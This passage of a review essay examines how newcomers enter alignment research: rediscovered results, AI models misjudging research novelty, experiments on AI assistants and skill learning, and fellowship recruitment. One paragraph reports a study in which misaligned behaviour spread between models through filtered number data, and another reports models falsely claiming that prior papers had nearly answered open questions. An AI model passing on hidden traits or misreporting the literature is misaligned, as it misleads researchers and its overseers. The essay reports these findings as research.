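The mistake was therefore in the guide rather than the research paper. Nanda wasn't a newcomer either, as he had already worked at Anthropic (Filan, 2023). By 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda listed Vig's paper first among work using the technique. Their list also includes a variant from 2019, so even the corrected history may not go back far enough. *PatchLens* (2026), a teaching tool for non-experts, presents activation patching as an application of causal mediation analysis, which gives beginners the search term they need.

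### Superposition: 2016 and after

Casper's best example concerns neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Chris Olah and colleagues described such neurons in image networks in 2017, and in 2020 they called them "polysemantic". They used "superposition" for how a network overlaps many features in fewer neurons.

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, had already used "superposition" for something similar. They first posted the paper in January 2016 and later revised it. They studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, and asked what happens when a word has several meanings. For "tie", they found roughly:

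v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(clothing) + α₂ v(drawn match) + α₃ v(fastening)

In their theory, the weights depend on how often people use each meaning. If a word had two meanings and people used the first 70% of the time, its vector would be about 0.7 times the first meaning's vector plus 0.3 times the second's. They separated the meanings with sparse coding, which builds each word's vector from a few directions in a shared set of about 2,000. Sparse autoencoders, which became popular in interpretability in 2023, similarly break down a model's internal activity.

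So by 2016, researchers had the basic idea, the term for it and a method for separating a word's meanings. But Arora and colleagues studied one fixed vector per word, whereas the activity inside a language model changes with the context. Later researchers found overlapping features in the neurons of working networks and suggested why the overlap occurs. Nanda explains that it may be part of how models perform well, in which case a design that truly prevented it would make them worse.

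Casper thought the later contributions were not very novel, which is fair for the basic idea but gives the additions too little credit. He also accepted that Olah and colleagues seemed to know of related research under another name, "entanglement", and that a 2022 paper from the same line of work discussed that research more thoroughly.

Neither case is about newcomers. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", and the critic was the one still studying for a doctorate. Newcomers learn from guides that experienced researchers write, and those guides have left things out, but this is only indirect evidence that newcomers rediscover results. Nobody has counted how many first projects repeat published work.

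### When repetition helps and what it costs

Repeating a result can be worthwhile. Somebody who works out activation patching on their own will probably understand it better than somebody who only read about it. Finding superposition in both word vectors and image networks makes it more likely that superposition is general. Later work can also improve a known method. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which Nanda co-wrote, compared versions of activation patching and found that the choice of version could change the conclusion.

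However, a newcomer can get most of these benefits by deliberately replicating a paper and extending it, and has the advantage of knowing what the result should be. Not knowing the literature helps mainly with originality, and Akash's suggestion of writing down naive ideas before reading would preserve most of that.

The more serious problem is missing a stronger baseline or method. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that if the noise in the ROME experiment is slightly too weak, the model may still recover the right answer. They recommend changing words in the prompt instead. Vig and colleagues had already done this in 2020, when they replaced "nurse" with "man". A beginner who thought the technique started with ROME might have used noise and missed the more reliable method in the older paper.

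The same can happen with probes, such as the one in the two-week deception project. By 2019, language-processing researchers had found that many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. The newcomer should also run the probe on a copy of the model with random weights. If the probe scores just as well there, it is probably picking up patterns in the text rather than anything the model learned.

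A false claim of novelty is usually easier to fix. The experiment may be sound, and adding a sentence about the earlier paper is enough. If the claim isn't corrected, it gives credit to the wrong people and can lead reviewers to distrust the rest of the work.

### Asking an AI model whether an idea is new

Many newcomers would now ask an AI model before searching themselves. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, tested models with 40 questions from papers accepted at a language-modelling conference. The papers appeared after the models were trained and were excluded from their searches, so the questions should have looked open.

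When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly judged 39 of the 40 questions (98%) unstudied. When a researcher asked in the ordinary way, it plainly said so for only three (8%). The other five systems had the same problem, with gaps of 30 to 62 percentage points.

Most of the remaining answers described the question as open but claimed that related papers had nearly answered it. In one test, 34 of 43 such claims were wrong. The models caught 31 of those mistakes when they checked the papers separately.

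They were much clearer about questions that researchers had already answered. When Zyskind supplied the answering papers, the six systems plainly reported the earlier study in 88–100% of ordinary answers. GPT-6 Astra's results show how much this depends on having the paper:

| Question | Correct when asked yes or no | Plainly correct in an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 98% | 8% |
| Studied, answering paper supplied | 100% | 100% |
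| Studied, paper missing but model remembers it | 92% | 62% |
| Studied, paper missing and model doesn't remember it | 21% | 14% |

If the search works, newcomers whose question has already been answered will find that out and are unlikely to repeat the work by accident. But someone with an open question is told that others have mostly answered it, and may give up. Good first projects are especially at risk because many of them extend a published paper, and the models give more hedged answers when there is close prior work. When Zyskind replaced the closest paper with one that shared only the topic, the share of hedged answers about the same open questions fell from 61% to 33%.

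It is unknown whether newcomers actually drop such projects. Zyskind used AI models as stand-ins for researchers, and the models recommended dropping the project in response to only one of 240 answers. They more often gave the reasonable advice to explain what was new. A nervous beginner might react worse to the same answer.

The last row of the table shows the old problem again. If the paper that answers the question uses different vocabulary and the search misses it, the model's output probably won't include a warning.

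### A search for a first project

For a two-week project, a day of searching is probably enough. The deception project can serve as an example.

1. Split the question into claims. One is that a probe can detect false statements at all, another is that it works when a manager puts pressure on the model, and a third is that it beats a reader who sees only the report.

2. Collect other names for each claim. "Lie detection", "truthfulness" and "latent knowledge" may lead to different papers. An AI model can suggest terms from other fields, and a survey from outside alignment can supply more.

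3. Search academic papers and the alignment forums. One novelty-checking prompt in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) tells the model not to count blogs as prior academic work. An alignment newcomer who copied it could miss years of forum research.

4. Follow citations from the closest papers in both directions, including at least one paper older than the subfield's usual tutorials. Stop when new searches mostly return papers already on the list.

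5. Read the three closest papers and note whether each has the same setting, method, outcome and study design. Then ask an AI model, in a fresh session, for a yes-or-no judgement, and have it check each paper's full text separately. Avoid asking "Is this research question novel?", which was among the phrasings with the largest gaps in Zyskind's tests.

6. Decide claim by claim. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, found that one automated check caught all 380 disguised copies of published papers but also rejected 96% of 400 ideas that researchers later realised at least in part. Their own method examined individual claims before judging the whole proposal, and it caught 97% of the copies while rejecting only 1.5% of the later ideas. When they changed it to reject any proposal with one central claim that looked known, it rejected 57% of them.

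The first claim in the deception project is already known, so the newcomer should cite the earlier work and use its best probe as a baseline. If the other two claims are still open, the project can go ahead. If somebody has already tested all three, the newcomer can replicate the result in a few days and change one thing, such as the kind of pressure.

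## Learning experiments: whether AI assistants teach or replace skill

A newcomer who has found an open question still has to write the code to answer it, and many now learn to do this alone with an AI assistant. If one of them finishes a first project in two weeks with working code, they may have learned some research engineering, or the assistant may have done it for them. The code could look the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the newcomer still lacks engineering skill.

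Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does a task during practice, from learning, which is a lasting change in what they can do. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, applies this distinction to AI assistants. Researchers can measure performance from the work people produce with the assistant, but to measure learning they have to take the assistant away:

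learning = unaided ability afterwards − unaided ability before

Suppose a newcomer can fix 4 out of 10 bugs before a project, fixes 9 out of 10 with an assistant during it, and can still fix only 4 out of 10 alone afterwards. Their performance more than doubled while they had the assistant, but their own skill at fixing bugs didn't improve. This can happen because people learn partly through some of the effort of practice, such as finding their own mistakes.

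### Learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers using Trio, a Python library. Trio lets a program do several things at once, such as sending a second request while it waits for the answer to the first. Alignment researchers write similar code when they send hundreds of prompts to a model.

None of the programmers had used Trio, but all of them wrote Python at least once a week and had tried AI coding assistants. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, calls them "mostly junior" in its summary of the study, though 29 of the 52 had at least seven years of coding experience.

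After a short warm-up, the programmers had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed every second while other functions ran, then a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write a complete, correct answer on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding bugs. The programmers knew that a quiz was coming but were told to work as fast as possible.

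The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The effect was about 0.74 standard deviations, so if the scores followed a bell curve, the average person without AI would have scored higher than about 77% of the people with it. If AI had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time.

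The assistant saved about two minutes on average, which could easily be due to chance. It did help people finish. Four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time on the second task, and nobody with AI did.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the median programmer with AI. Some errors were typing mistakes, but others came from misunderstanding Trio. For example, a programmer who forgets to make Python wait for a Trio function gets a warning and has to understand how Trio works to fix the mistake. Shen and Tamkin think that solving such problems on their own taught people to debug. That seems plausible, but they didn't vary the number of errors separately from access to AI.

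### Six ways to use the assistant

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
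| Asked a little at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, about the same as the programmers without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%, so they account for essentially all of the difference between the groups with and without AI. People who retyped the assistant's code scored about the same as people who pasted it, so retyping didn't seem to help.

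The programmers chose how to use the assistant, so these results don't show that asking for explanations protects learning. Someone who already understood the general idea behind Trio would find it easier both to ask a good question and to pass the quiz. The 86% also comes from only two people.

Researchers have to assign the kind of help at random to settle this. Fan describes a trial that did so with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Compared with students who had no AI, those given a standard GPT-4 tutor scored 48% higher on practice problems but 17% lower on a later exam they took without help. Students given a version that offered hints and withheld solutions scored 127% higher on the practice problems, with no detectable loss on the exam.

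The assistant's design also mattered in *AI Cosmos* (2026). People's immediate learning gains were about 0.56 standard deviations larger with an AI system built for teaching than with a plain assistant. The system's advantage over an AI model acting as a teacher was smaller and could be due to chance.

Access to an ordinary assistant doesn't always reduce learning either. In another experiment in Fan's review, with 211 people, access raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later.

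### When an agent writes the code

Many programmers now use agents, which edit code directly. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Half, chosen at random, used an agent. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

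The agent users finished the game faster and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on 12 questions about their own code. The students then had to add features with only the chatbot's help. The agent users did slightly better, apparently because they started with better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version, the agent users did worse, although this adjustment loses some of the protection against bias that random assignment gives.

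The students had also taken a quiz on web programming at the start. Among the chatbot users, those who knew more built better games. Among the agent users, weaker students built games about as good as those of stronger students. The weaker students understood their code less, but this gap in skill wasn't visible in the finished games.

Students who reviewed and approved the agent's changes file by file got 78% of the questions right, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically. But the reviewers had also known more to begin with, and they still scored below the chatbot group's average. Most of the questions were about code the students couldn't see in full, so the scores partly reflected memory, which matters less to a researcher who can open the file.

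### Logic puzzles and programming contests

Two other studies look at different kinds of practice. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 adults puzzles in which they used five clues to put six objects in order. Everyone worked alone at first. For the next 20 minutes, one randomly assigned group continued alone, another could buy cheap hints, and a third could buy more expensive ones. Each hint revealed the correct position of one object. Then everyone worked alone again.

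People without hints improved the most, by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, compared with 1.66 for those with expensive hints and 1.32 for those with cheap hints. This order is consistent with hints replacing learning, but the evidence is weak. The difference between no hints and cheap hints passed only a lenient statistical test, and a standard two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.2. More clearly, the cheap-hint group ended up slower than the group without hints (112 seconds a puzzle compared with 92), though no less accurate.

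People who spent more of the middle period thinking before they asked for help improved more, while the number of hints they bought made no difference. Wu and colleagues didn't assign people's thinking time, so more motivated people may have both thought longer and learned more. The hints were also always correct and came without explanations, unlike an assistant's answers.

Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao linked some of them to two contests that forbid AI, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Codeforces doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao looked for signs of it in users' practice, namely more problems solved on the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem, and fewer quick retries after a failure.

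Among users with no link to either contest, those who showed these signs more strongly gained less in their Codeforces ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in the pattern was associated with a gain about 18 points smaller, compared with an average gain of about 300. There was no clear relationship among users with a link to the contests. Among ICPC contestants who had started competing since mid-2021, those whose practice had shifted further towards the pattern were on teams that scored slightly higher.

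Yao proposes that some people use AI in place of practice while others use it to practise better, and that qualifying rounds without AI screen out the first group. This explanation fits the results, but the ICPC finding is based on only 67 of these newer contestants. The change in practice also didn't clearly begin when GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT came out, and it was largest on problems that AI handled badly. Yao calls the contrast between the two groups of Codeforces users suggestive.

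Suppose a Codeforces user starts solving most problems on the first attempt and their rating stalls. AI may have replaced their practice, but they may also have moved to easier problems or lost interest after getting a job. Yao can't rule out these other explanations, even with 10,419 users, because AI use wasn't randomly assigned. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned AI access, so people about to lose interest were equally likely to end up in either group. This lets them attribute the lower quiz scores to AI access with only 52 people. However, their experiment took about an hour, while Yao's data cover years of practice and contests that people cared about winning.

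### How mentors and employers can both be right

Nanda writes in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* that the MATS fellows he supervised around March 2025 were strikingly better than those of about six months earlier. He attributes "a good chunk" of the improvement to better language models, and thinks anyone who doesn't make them a core part of their coding is probably making a mistake. This is his impression, without a comparison group, and he may also have become better at choosing and supervising fellows.

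A survey of 331 Microsoft developers, *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), gives his view some support. About 37% described using AI to do work they couldn't do before, and 45% described doing familiar work faster.

Employers were more worried in late 2025. Interviewees told MATS that juniors uncritically accept AI-written code, which turns into "spaghetti code" that somebody has to rewrite. Some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years and they were moving towards agents that build whole features. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. In a comment, the study's author added that AI companies still wanted Iterators but admitted that AI would largely replace those skills. The companies were looking for people with much better research taste. The automated researchers in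 Chen's study already do some of the technical work.

These accounts are compatible because they cover different things. Nanda sees what fellows produce with AI in a few months, Shen and Tamkin measured what people could do once they no longer had AI, and employers see how well people judge AI-written code that colleagues will depend on. The same person could impress Nanda with work done using AI, but fail the Trio quiz and judge code too poorly to satisfy an employer.

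AI may also help newcomers learn some research skills while keeping them from learning others. Suppose an assistant lets a fellow run 30 experiments in three months instead of 10. The fellow gets less practice at debugging but three times as many chances to find out whether an experiment was worth running. That could help with research taste, which people otherwise learn slowly. Nobody has tested this idea, and it conflicts somewhat with Nanda's belief that the slow skills build on the fast ones, including debugging.

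Yao describes the closest evidence on a similar timescale, a three-month experiment with patent lawyers. The lawyers drafted better documents with AI. On a later task without AI, only the senior lawyers did better than the comparison group. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly, so AI may have taught some of them and replaced practice for others.

If employers are right about the future, newcomers have less reason to become fast at writing code by hand, but they still need to recognise bad code. The two skills are hard to separate completely. In Balepur's experiment, the agent users who already knew more about web programming understood the agent's code best.

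None of the experiments involved alignment research. A web game can be checked against its rules, but research code can run perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz immediately after the tasks, so they didn't measure what people remembered a month later. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are also well behind current models. Newer agents make fewer mistakes, leaving users less to debug, which could reduce learning further, but they may also be better teachers. If agents become reliable enough that nobody needs to check ordinary code, losing that skill will matter less, though researchers would still have to know whether an experiment answered their question.

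### What to do unaided in a first project

The debugging results suggest that newcomers on a first project should do any part unaided if it is new to them and a mistake in it could change the result without stopping the program. The assistant can do the rest. Nobody has tested this rule on newcomers.

The happiness vector contains a good example of such a mistake. Programs often process several prompts together and add filler tokens to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. Suppose every prompt ends up with 20 tokens, the happy prompts have 10 real ones and the sad prompts have 16. Suppose also that one activation is 2 at every real token, whatever the mood, and 0 at the filler. A program that forgets to leave out the filler will calculate:

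happy average = (10 × 2 + 10 × 0)/20 = 1.0

sad average = (16 × 2 + 4 × 0)/20 = 1.6

The difference should be zero, but the program gives −0.6. The "happiness" vector partly represents the length of the prompts. Nothing crashes, and the vector may seem to work. Someone who has written the averaging code themselves is more likely to check for this when an agent writes it.

| Part of the project | First time | Reason |
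|---|---|---|
| Recording and averaging the activations | Unaided | Filler tokens or the wrong layer give a plausible but wrong vector |
| Adding the vector as the model writes | Unaided | The model still produces text if the program adds it in the wrong place |
| Choosing the controls | Unaided, then ask for criticism | A missing control causes no error |
| Reading the steered text | Unaided | A rating can hide babble |
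| Writing the 64 prompts | Assistant | A person can read them all in a few minutes |
| Saving files and drawing graphs | Assistant | Most mistakes are easy to see |

"Unaided" here means without AI-written code or fixes. Documentation and web searches are fine, since the programmers without AI in Shen and Tamkin's experiment had both. Asking the AI about concepts is probably fine too. When something breaks, the newcomer could spend 20 minutes on it before asking for a hint, and ask for the solution only if the hint doesn't help. The 20 minutes is a guess, but the mathematics trial is a good reason to ask for hints before solutions.

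It helps to switch the assistant off in the code editor instead of resolving not to use it. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of participants who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, and in another, about 25% did despite stricter warnings.

A few days later, the newcomer can check what they have learned by changing the code without AI, for instance to make it steer at two layers at once. They can also ask an assistant to plant three silent errors in a copy of the code, then try to find them. If they succeed at both, they can reasonably let an agent write that part in the next project.

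The right division of work also depends on the person. Fan points out that someone can be an expert in one area while still learning another. An experienced software engineer could let an agent write most of the code from the start but should plan the controls alone. A physicist with years of experience designing experiments but little writing software should probably do the opposite.

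## Recruitment records: how entry routes shape the gaps

Newcomers may have different gaps partly because they enter the field in different ways. Someone who comes through a reading group has practised reading and arguing, perhaps for years, while someone who gets into a fellowship largely on coding ability may never have had to explain why AI could be dangerous. A fellow who needs a finished paper within three months also has a good reason to avoid questions that might not produce a result. Programmes' records and participants' accounts fit these explanations fairly well, but they also fit others.

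### From a Cambridge reading group to an online course

In 2020, the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge, England, was a group that met to discuss a technical paper or blog post. Many people came once and didn't return because they couldn't follow the conversation. Experienced members kept having to explain the same basic ideas. Nobody had made it clear whether people needed to know any machine learning to attend. Even the regulars had large, random gaps in what they knew.

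The usual advice to beginners elsewhere was to read everything on the Alignment Forum or talk to researchers. But the forum doesn't show which posts matter, and only fairly confident people will ask a stranger for a call. Most universities offered little help. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger of the University of Montreal recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra says safety is now a "super, super hot topic" among students.

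In November 2020, Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, offered to put together a curriculum. He and Evan Hubinger taught the first version to ten leaders of AI safety groups early in 2021. The organisers opened the second round to people around the world. They expected about 50 applications, received roughly 250, and accepted 168 people. The course became AI Safety Fundamentals, and two of the organisers later founded BlueDot Impact.

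The course was meant to give everyone the same overview of the field, so that they could take part in discussions without years of unguided reading. Each week for seven weeks, participants read for about two hours and then talked for an hour and a half in groups of about five, for a total of roughly 25 hours. An optional project of about ten hours followed. The organisers knew that this left out most of the practical work, and they listed machine learning training and help with technical projects among the things the field still needed.

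The curriculum included written exercises, but participants' feedback suggests that many people skipped them because the facilitators never asked about them. Many of those who tried a project wanted more time or support. One wanted a 15-minute chat about the scope of their idea before starting.

However, the course may have led some people to read less. One participant said it gave them the confidence to start writing instead of following every link to every paper in case somebody had already refuted them. Applicants also presumably liked reading and discussion, so they might have run few experiments even without the course.

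BlueDot also removed the week on agent foundations, theoretical research on what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions, from later versions of its course. A newcomer could then finish the course with little practice in experiments and little exposure to the oldest kind of alignment theory.

### Selection by coding ability

Early on, MATS described its ideal applicant as having an understanding of alignment equivalent to having completed the Cambridge course, experience of technical research, and strong motivation to reduce catastrophic risk. Its admissions process has since become much longer. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending 22 hours on an unsuccessful application: four on the general form, 13 on applications to particular mentors, two on a coding test and three on a further work test.

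The coding test was therefore a small part of the process, at least for this applicant. But a programme can compare a thousand applicants' coding scores in minutes, while somebody has to read and judge each essay about AI risk.

In an online argument in late 2025, a critic with hiring experience in the field claimed that half of MATS fellows couldn't really explain, even at the end of the programme, why AI might be an existential risk. MATS's leadership disagreed and said that fellows' technical ability had risen steadily. A person who was a fellow in both 2023 and 2025 partly agreed with the critic, saying that they had met people in 2025 who seemed never to have thought about the risk, although most fellows were very concerned about it. Nobody in the argument cited a test of what fellows knew.

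MATS did agree that fellows now spend more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than three years earlier, and considered this an improvement. It had tried reading groups and strategy workshops several times, but few fellows took much interest. One commenter suspected this was because fellows were competing for funding to extend their projects.

Selecting people for their coding doesn't by itself make them less likely to know the case for risk. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 60 places. Among the applicants, 200 are excellent programmers and 300 can explain the case for risk. If the two abilities are unrelated, 60 applicants have both. A programme that picks 60 of the excellent programmers without asking about risk will get about 18 who can explain it, or 30%, the same share as among all applicants. It could have avoided this gap by selecting for both abilities, since enough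 applicants had both to fill every place.

The share would fall below 30% if excellent programmers were less likely than other applicants to know the argument. That could happen as fellowships become a well-known route to highly paid jobs. The share could also fall over time even if the tests stayed the same, because early cohorts drew on people who had cared about AI safety for years, and many of them have now been through the programme.

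Some programmes ask for knowledge of both machine learning and safety. Sydney AI Safety warns that its fellowship is a poor fit for applicants who don't know basic machine learning, such as gradient descent, or core safety concepts. It also discourages people who want to spend all their time coding.

The former MATS fellow proposed a short test, taken without internet access or AI, with questions such as why reinforcement learning might lead a system to seek power. One objection was that applicants would just learn the answers. Another was that people can build useful research tools without believing in the risk. The second objection is weaker than it looks, because applicants can explain an argument without accepting it.

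### Three months to produce a result

Fellowships may also affect which questions newcomers choose. Suppose a fellow can either extend a published paper, with a 90% chance of a publishable result, or try a more important question, with a 30% chance. If a result on the more important question would be worth four times as much to the field, that project has the higher expected value (0.3 × 4 = 1.2, compared with 0.9). But a fellow who needs a paper to get a job would sensibly choose to extend the published paper.

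One MATS mentor who viewed the posters at the end of a recent cohort thought most of the projects were fairly shallow. The mentor accepted that deep work is hard to finish in three months, but also blamed incentives, since fellows' careers benefit most from results that other people can easily see. As an intern in 2017, this mentor spent three months mostly thinking about AI safety and produced only a few blog posts. The mentor has since looked for fellows who would be happy to do the same.

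Only 21.5% of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes had done at least one other fellowship, according to a check of their profiles. Some of the rest may have chosen plenty of research questions at university or in a job, but many probably hadn't.

MATS makes fellows explain why their question matters. *Apply to MATS 8.0*, the announcement for its summer 2025 cohort, describes the same kind of research plan that the 2023 cohort wrote. The programme ended with a ten-minute poster presentation. The research plan counts against the claim that fellowships reward only the finished product, but a fellow can write a good plan for a question that a mentor chose.

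Short programmes can also produce surprising results. Fellows at Anthropic studied a model that had been made to prefer owls and then generated sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, even after the numbers were carefully filtered, as long as both models started from the same base model. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way. Most people would have considered this project risky, but one success doesn't show how often fellows choose such questions or how many of those projects fail.

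Fellows also respond to what sponsors ask for. When OpenAI announced its 2026 safety fellowship, it said it was especially interested in "empirically grounded, technically strong" work. An applicant with an interesting theoretical question could reasonably decide to propose an experiment instead.

### More fellows than mentors can supervise

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reviews what its author could find in April 2026 about hiring and training in the field. It projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026 and puts acceptance rates at many of these programmes below 3%. By comparison, 80,000 Hours estimated that the whole technical field had about 300 people in 2022.

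The figures are rough. The acceptance rates came from the author's own then-unpublished research, and the author had been in AI safety for four months. The review also relies heavily on posts by MATS and Ryan Kidd, though several people with more experience gave feedback on it.

A 3% acceptance rate also makes the field sound more closed than it may be, because people apply to several programmes. Suppose 1,000 people all apply to the same ten fellowships, each with 30 places. Each fellowship accepts 3% of its applicants, but if nobody takes more than one place, 300 people, or 30%, get in somewhere.

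Acceptance rates are also weak evidence of fellows' quality. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Its fellows may have improved, but the rate could have fallen just because thousands of unsuitable people started applying. The review adds that even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well, and that staff with thousands of applications can spend very little time on each. Many good applicants therefore probably miss out by chance.

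The review finds the same shortage of supervisors that MATS found in its interviews with employers. A hypothetical example shows how quickly the shortage can get worse. In the first year, a field has 200 fellows and 100 mentors, and each mentor has six hours a week for supervision. The number of fellows grows by 50% a year. A tenth of each year's fellows become mentors three years later, and there are no other new mentors.

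| Year | Fellows | Mentors | Supervision per fellow each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 3 hours |
| 2 | 300 | 100 | 2 hours |
| 3 | 450 | 100 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 4 | 675 | 120 | 1 hour 4 minutes |
| 5 | 1,013 | 150 | 53 minutes |
| 6 | 1,519 | 195 | 46 minutes |

By the sixth year the number of mentors is growing by 30% a year, but fellows are still getting less of their time. If the pattern continued, supervision would eventually settle at about half an hour a week. The delay before fellows become mentors causes most of the shortfall, because today's mentors come from the much smaller cohorts of several years ago.

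A mentor who has three hours a week for a fellow can read some raw data and ask why the fellow wants to run the next experiment. A mentor with 46 minutes a week may only have time to fix the current problem and suggest what to do next. The fellow might still produce a decent paper but would get less practice at choosing questions and working independently. Busy mentors may also prefer applicants who can already code, because those applicants need less help.

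Programmes can protect supervision by admitting fewer people. *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an analysis of MATS admissions, reports that the programme places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. Because there are so few fellows per mentor, the shortage of supervision shows up mainly in the number of applicants MATS rejects. Three cohorts of that size would produce about 360 fellows a year, roughly one in six of the total the review expects. The rest may get more or less supervision than MATS fellows.

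A shortage of mentors doesn't explain all the evidence. According to the review, many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that too few applicants meet their standards, or that they fail to recognise those who do. In a discussion under *tilmanr's Shortform*, one participant argued that the real bottleneck is the lack of paid jobs after the fellowship. More mentors wouldn't create those jobs, and more competition for them would give fellows an even stronger reason to choose a safe project.

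### Experienced people changing career

The career changers interviewed in 2026 had an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law, government and consulting. Their accounts suggest familiarity with the AI safety community can matter more than their previous work. Nine said they didn't know which signals employers were looking for. One was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what kind of project would count. Another described the same experience differently depending on whether an organisation seemed to care more about alignment or competence.

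This could reproduce the reading group's bias. Someone can learn the right vocabulary, attend events and follow the forums without running an experiment. A professional who spent years managing a difficult technical project may look less committed only because they have never heard of the events.

Applying can also take a lot of time that people could have spent practising. One interviewee went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. yeedrag spent 22 hours on a single application, which is enough time for one of the short projects that Nanda recommends.

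Seven interviewees said better feedback was one of the field's biggest opportunities for improvement. Many rejected candidates couldn't tell whether they lacked a skill, had described themselves badly or had applied at the wrong time. *How to Properly Reject AI Safety Fellowship Applicants* (2026) arranges fellowships on a grid by applicant readiness and track (technical, policy or generalist). Its author filled it in with Claude's help and calls the placements somewhat impressionistic. A rejected applicant could use the grid to find a more suitable programme but would still not know what to improve.

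Most of the career changers came to the study through an earlier article about recruitment problems, so unhappy candidates were probably more likely to take part. Many were looking for work in operations, policy or communications. Their experience is decent evidence that the field's signals confuse outsiders, but much weaker evidence about which skills and knowledge alignment researchers lack.

### Researchers who study people

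Fellowships can also produce a gap in research with human participants, because they don't teach this skill or ask for it. Employers may not notice the gap. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about this kind of research and interviewed 17 of them. Alignment needs some of it. For example, finding out whether people can supervise an AI system that knows more than they do eventually requires testing people.

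Several interviewees described being discouraged. One said their mentors opposed working with human subjects. Another had failed to persuade an adviser who cared mainly about benchmarks, and was trying to fit the questions they found important into what still looked like an ordinary AI doctorate. A third wanted to be accepted as a theorist and feared that colleagues would dismiss studies of people as "woman" research.

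In the survey, practical obstacles seemed to matter more overall than effects on careers or publication. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), respondents rated lack of time 2.6 on average and lack of funding 2.3, while effects on their careers and on publication each averaged about 1. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had planned a study of people using AI that would have cost about $300,000.

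A fellowship makes the time problem worse. Suppose a fellow wants to test whether an AI system's explanations help people catch its mistakes. If ethics approval takes five weeks and recruitment takes three, only four weeks of a twelve-week programme remain. The fellow could instead have another AI model play the users and get results in a week. Many people would choose the simulation, even with an enthusiastic mentor, and would finish the fellowship without learning how to recruit participants or write a clear question for them.

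Bo and colleagues argue that existing fellowships reflect the field's "methodological insularity" and recommend adding tracks for human research. This is their interpretation, since they didn't compare what different fellowships teach. All of the researchers, and most of their interviewees, had experience of research with people. Many respondents came to the study through one conference, and respondents averaged more than four years in the field, so the study describes the people who train newcomers at least as much as it describes newcomers.

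Technical researchers did report more difficulty from being unsure about the methods than social scientists did (1.9 compared with 0.87 on the same scale). They also worked with other disciplines less often. A technical mentor may therefore steer a fellow away from human research simply because the mentor doesn't know how to supervise it.

### Selection, training or incentives

Each route's programmes could produce its gap by admitting people who already have it, failing to teach the missing skill, or rewarding people for doing something else.

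| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Fellows have the gap on the first day | The same skills test for all applicants, before admission |
| Training | The gap changes more for fellows than for similar people outside the programme | A second test for both groups after the programme |
| Incentives | Fellows can use the skill when asked, but don't use it in their own projects | A change in what earns funding or a job, for half of the fellows |

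The existing records contain a hint of each, but not enough to tell them apart. The skipped exercises in the Cambridge course seem to be an effect of incentives, because the material was available and the discussions gave people no reason to use it. But some participants didn't find the exercises useful.

According to the former fellow, the 2023 MATS cohort had to take an online course in safety fundamentals beforehand and the 2025 cohort didn't. If the 2025 fellows knew less about the risk, dropping the course could be the reason. But the applicants and mentors had also changed, and the former fellow doubted that a short course could give anyone a deep understanding.

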